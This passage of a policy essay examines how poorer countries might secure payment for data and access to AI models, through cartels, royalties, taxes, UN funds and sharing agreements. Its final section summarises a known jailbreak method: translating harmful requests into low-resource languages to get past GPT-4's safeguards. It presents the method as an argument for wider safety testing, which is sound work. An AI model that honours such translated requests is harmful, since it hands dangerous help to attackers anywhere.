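Such an organisation would be a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to hold out for better terms. A cartel needs control of most of the supply, buyers who have no substitute, and members who keep to the agreement. The obvious model is OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. It met the first two conditions in 1973, when its members produced more than half of the world's oil and cars could run on little else, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. But the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC's main members exceeded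 their agreed production quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009.

Data exporters would start from a weaker position than oil exporters, because developers can replace most of the data that poorer countries supply. They would also find it harder to stop members from cheating. Suppose 20 countries with similar hospital records sell them through one organisation, and a developer needs only one set. The organisation asks for $100 million and divides it equally, so each member gets $5 million. A member that secretly sells its own records for $30 million gets six times as much. It also keeps the records, whereas an oil exporter that cheats uses up oil it could have sold later. Another member can then offer its own records for $20 million.

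The developer also keeps its copy, so the organisation cannot charge for the same records again next year.

Bargaining is easier when the buyer needs data from every member or constantly needs fresh data, as with bird flu. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 virus to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Indonesia had many of the world's human cases, and the virus kept changing, so laboratories could not rely on old samples. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed that companies using shared flu samples would reserve some of their vaccines or medicines for poorer countries in a pandemic. Flu companies also pay a combined $28 million a year towards preparedness.

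Indonesia therefore got much of what it wanted without a cartel. But the negotiations took more than four years, and in the meantime the world had less information about a dangerous virus. Few other kinds of data are as urgent or as hard to replace. Records of a new local disease might be, but ordinary web text is not.

### What a royalty would bring in

Iron ore has a price per tonne. Data has nothing comparable, so a royalty would probably have to be a share of an AI company's revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the company says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. That gives

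$50 billion / 1.2 billion ≈ $42 per user a year,

and a 5% royalty on $42 is about $2. A country with 20 million users would receive about $42 million a year.

This figure is an overestimate for most emerging economies, because the average includes American companies that buy subscriptions for thousands of employees. If the country's users bring in a tenth of the average, the royalty falls to about $4 million. That would pay for a year's rental of five servers that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, enough for some 5,500 officials.

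Harari hoped that a share of the profits would help countries cope when robots replace textile workers. AI revenue may grow a great deal, and other companies would pay too. If AI companies together earned ten times as much from the same users, the lower estimate would rise to $42 million. That would replace only about a thousandth of what Bangladesh earns from garment exports, which is nearly $40 billion a year.

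Many countries would receive even less if the royalty were divided in proportion to the data each one supplies. A 5% royalty on all of OpenAI's revenue would come to $2.5 billion. Hindi makes up 0.2% of the Common Crawl archive, and at that share Hindi speakers would receive $5 million, or less than one cent each.

The Cali Fund, which governments agreed to create in 2024 under the UN's biodiversity convention, is probably the closest existing scheme. Companies that profit from digital copies of genetic sequences, many of them from species in poorer countries, are supposed to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but payment is voluntary. The first contribution, from a British start-up in 2025, was reportedly $1,000.

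### Keeping data at home and taxing AI

A government can also act alone, through its authority over data and sales within its borders.

Data-localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data in the country. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to keep their Indian payment data only in India. It later barred Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers for almost a year for not complying. The ban shows that a country with a large market can enforce such a rule against a powerful American company. Localisation can keep data away from foreign developers, but it raises no revenue and can keep useful AI out. If Kenya had banned all export of patients' notes, even with names removed, Penda Health's clinics would have needed a model hosted in Kenya.

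Digital services taxes raise revenue by taxing what large online companies earn from users in a country, even if the companies report their profits elsewhere. Kenya had such a tax at 1.5% from 2021, and replaced it at the end of 2024 with one that amounts to 3% of revenue.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing AI developers a percentage of what they charge for tokens. The money would go to the country where the user is, wherever the model runs, so countries without AI companies would benefit. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, which spares businesses but exempts a large part of AI companies' sales.

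A tax office would have to know how many tokens the developer really sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to check the count independently. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods still have unsolved technical problems. A country like Malawi also has little power to make an American cloud company audit an American developer in Virginia.

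Companies that host open-weight models themselves would also escape the tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Such monitoring carries the same risk of outside control as chips that verify their location.

The table applies each measure to the country in the royalty example, using the lower estimate of about $83 million a year from its 20 million users. It also includes ordinary value-added tax (VAT), which Kenya already charges at 16% on foreign digital services.

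| Measure | Revenue a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data localisation | none | can block useful foreign services |
| Royalty of 5% | $4.2 million | no agreed way to value data |
| Digital services tax of 3% | $2.5 million | trade retaliation |
| Token tax of 10% | at most $8.3 million | hard to audit; misses self-hosted models |
| VAT of 16% | at most $13.3 million | users pay it |

VAT raises the most money and needs no new theory of who owns data. Local companies charge it too, so the United States has less reason to call it discrimination. Users pay VAT, but developers would probably pass much of any other tax on to them too. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could push out people who can barely afford AI, but the effect would depend on what the AI is used for. In the Kenyan clinics, a 10% tax would add less than half a cent per patient.

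Retaliation against a digital services tax can easily cost a country more than the tax raises. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had dropped its 6% tax on online advertising that April, while trying to avoid American tariffs. In a trade agreement that October, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Trade talks with the United States also cover data rules. Indonesia agreed in July 2025 to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States.

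Kenya sells the United States about $700 million of goods a year. If Washington added a 10% tariff and Kenyan exporters bore half of it, they would lose about $35 million a year, even if they sold as much as before. That is 14 times what the 3% tax would raise in the example.

Irwin and colleagues reply that countries can act in coalitions, as the EU did when it passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. The EU has some 450 million mostly well-off consumers, so companies will accept heavy demands to stay in its market. A coalition of poorer countries would be weaker but would still have some bargaining power. Twenty countries like the one in the example would have 400 million users, a third of OpenAI's total, although they would supply only about 3% of its revenue. A company that expects these users to become paying customers has a good reason to accept a modest tax.

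### What the New Delhi summit promised

Governments can also ask for access instead of money. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first held in the Global South. The South Centre is a policy institute run jointly by developing countries. Its paper *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) praises India for putting those countries' priorities at the centre of the discussions.

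Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union and a UN agency for rural development (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). On access, the participants "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic language, to take note of a document is to acknowledge it without committing to its terms. The declaration specifies no amount of money or number of chips, and it includes no promise to keep a model available.

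Less than four months after the summit, the US government's order led Anthropic to disable its two newest models worldwide, and India had no summit commitment that it could invoke.

Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are listed as endorsers of the declaration. They include Kenya, Ethiopia and Rwanda but not Nigeria, South Africa or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Businesses announced much larger sums. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports a $200 billion boost. Much of the money announced that week was for data centres that Indian conglomerates such as Reliance and Adani plan to build over many years. These may greatly increase India's computing capacity, but they give Malawi no right to use it. AI companies also made voluntary commitments, including one to share evidence of how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's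 *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). That evidence would help governments plan but would not give them access to a model.

A panel at the summit suggested that some needs are surprisingly cheap to meet. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* records one speaker's estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, a GPU being the kind of chip that runs AI. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives

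2,500,000 / 8,760 ≈ 285 chips running without a break.

At $2.50 an hour, this would cost about $6 million a year, and at the late-November price of Nvidia's newer B200, about $24 million. A single foundation could pay either amount. The estimate presumably reflects what researchers and start-ups could use now, since a continent of 1.5 billion people that relied on AI would need far more. Another panellist, Martin Tisné, warned against "white elephant" data centres that stand underused, which is a good reason to start by renting GPU time.

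### The United Nations

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were absent from all of the major AI governance initiatives. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at the UN talks that July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that most of the absent countries have now attended at least one meeting.

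That meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part. It finds little agreement on human rights, which the EU stressed and the main group of developing countries did not mention. Access to AI technology was the recurring theme most likely to lead to real commitments. But the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, cautioned in their summary, reproduced in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that countries must build capacity, "not access alone".

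The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. Its basic difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

Leaders took up the subject again at the General Assembly in September. They mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The prime minister of the Bahamas, Philip Davis, came closest to Harari's view. "This is colonisation by data", he said, as quoted in IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). Davis called data the newest raw material, but he also raised a cultural concern that Harari's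 economic argument leaves out. He worried that platforms could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their own identity that outsiders had shaped.

Other leaders made more specific requests. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. Tonga wanted control over its national data, and warned that companies might profit from Pacific biodiversity and traditional knowledge while returning little to the islands. Tonga's complaint resembles the grievance behind the Cali Fund. It is one of the stronger claims to payment because some of that knowledge exists nowhere else.

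The speeches show how far the idea of data colonies has spread among governments, but they are not evidence that it is correct. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, openly opposed their demands at a Security Council meeting the same week, saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A binding right of access to American models seems very unlikely while the US government holds that view.

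Funding has been slow to arrive. In July 2025 Guterres published a report on voluntary ways to finance a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country (quoted in Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). At the New Delhi summit he set a target of $3 billion for a global fund (UN News, 2026). In July 2026 he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and in November, weeks before leaving office, he was still proposing it.

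| Initiative | What it promises | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | wider access to AI resources | voluntary charters, principles and guidance notes |
| UN global fund | $3 billion | a proposal |
| UN capacity-building network | shared training and expertise | nominations of centres by more than 20 countries |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | a proposal |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese help with AI capacity | an organisation with 29 signatory countries |

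Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports the network's progress. Okolo and Raji describe the African fund, which accompanied a declaration that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed in April 2025. Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026) gives the number of countries in the Chinese organisation, which started work in July 2026. None of these initiatives has supplied chips that people in the Global South can use. The chips they do use have come mainly from national programmes, such as India's, and from companies.

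If the UN fund raised its $3 billion and divided it equally among the 118 countries that UNCTAD counted, each would get about $25 million. That is enough to rent more than 30 servers for a year, each able to run the best open-weight model, which is plenty for a small country's essential services. The money would not enable these countries to train frontier models, since American technology companies expect to spend more than 200 times the whole fund on computing this year.

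### Ways to guarantee access

Three proposals go further than a fund, and each borrows from an existing institution or process.

UNCTAD suggests a shared facility modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and their scientists share machines that no single member would build alone. A similar AI laboratory could give researchers from Ghana or Peru time on a large cluster. But the laboratory could not easily keep up with the frontier. CERN spends somewhat over a billion dollars a year, well under half of what 100,000 H100 chips cost at release.

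*Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (Digital Watch, 2025) describes a "GAVI for AI" proposed by Brazil's ITS Rio institute. Gavi, founded in 2000, combines the vaccine orders of many poor countries, negotiates a low price, and pays most of the bill with donors' money. An AI version could buy chip time and model subscriptions in the same way. Malawi alone is too small to get a discount or a written promise of notice before a shutdown, but a buyer representing 50 countries might get both.

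The third proposal links access to safety. In its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation pairs a common framework for testing frontier models with one for sharing computing, data and skills. Each side has a reason to agree, because countries with frontier developers want others to accept common safety rules and countries without them want something in return.

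The COVID-19 pandemic showed how such guarantees can fail. COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme that Gavi helped run, planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. One reason was that India, where its main supplier was based, held back exports in spring 2021 to fight its own epidemic. A government is most likely to break a promise to share when it feels endangered, which is also when others most need it to share. An AI agreement would be more dependable if a neutral country held a copy of the model and could run it after access was cut off. But developers would fear theft, and the US government might refuse to let the weights leave the country.

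Small states have also asked for protection against AI itself. At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, allAfrica reports, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to stop a foreign model in an emergency, whereas the exporter controls the kill switch Harari describes. Barbados could probably block a model's service to its territory, but it could not stop an agent that attacks it from elsewhere. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed making safety principles a condition for access to markets. That would work only if large markets joined in, because a developer would lose very little by leaving Barbados.

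### Whether wider access spreads dangerous abilities

Sharing powerful models more widely would also increase the risks of misuse and theft that restricted release is meant to limit. Sharing nuclear technology carried a similar risk. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection. India, which never signed, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A model can be much easier to misuse, because the user may only have to type a different request.

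Suppliers could share models for defensive uses first. National cybersecurity teams, hospitals and laboratories that watch for epidemics could get a new model before the general public, much as selected organisations did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same work whether the user means to repair it or exploit it, so suppliers would have to select trustworthy users, keep records of what they do and limit them to testing their own systems. Suppliers can do all this when users access the model remotely, but hardly any of it once a user has the weights. Remote access is therefore the safest way to share a model, but it also leaves the recipient most dependent on the supplier.

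Sharing a particular model becomes less dangerous over time. Even in cybersecurity, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, denying Ghana's cybersecurity team the older closed model no longer keeps those abilities from attackers. An agreement could give verified defenders early access and open the model to other users when comparable weights become public. Such an agreement would have shortened India's wait for Mythos.

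Wider access for testing can also make models safer. Users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 engaged with under 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% when the researchers tried several of these languages. An attacker anywhere can do the same with a translation program. Developers need native speakers to find and close such gaps, so a country that can test models in its own languages could offer this testing in exchange for early access.
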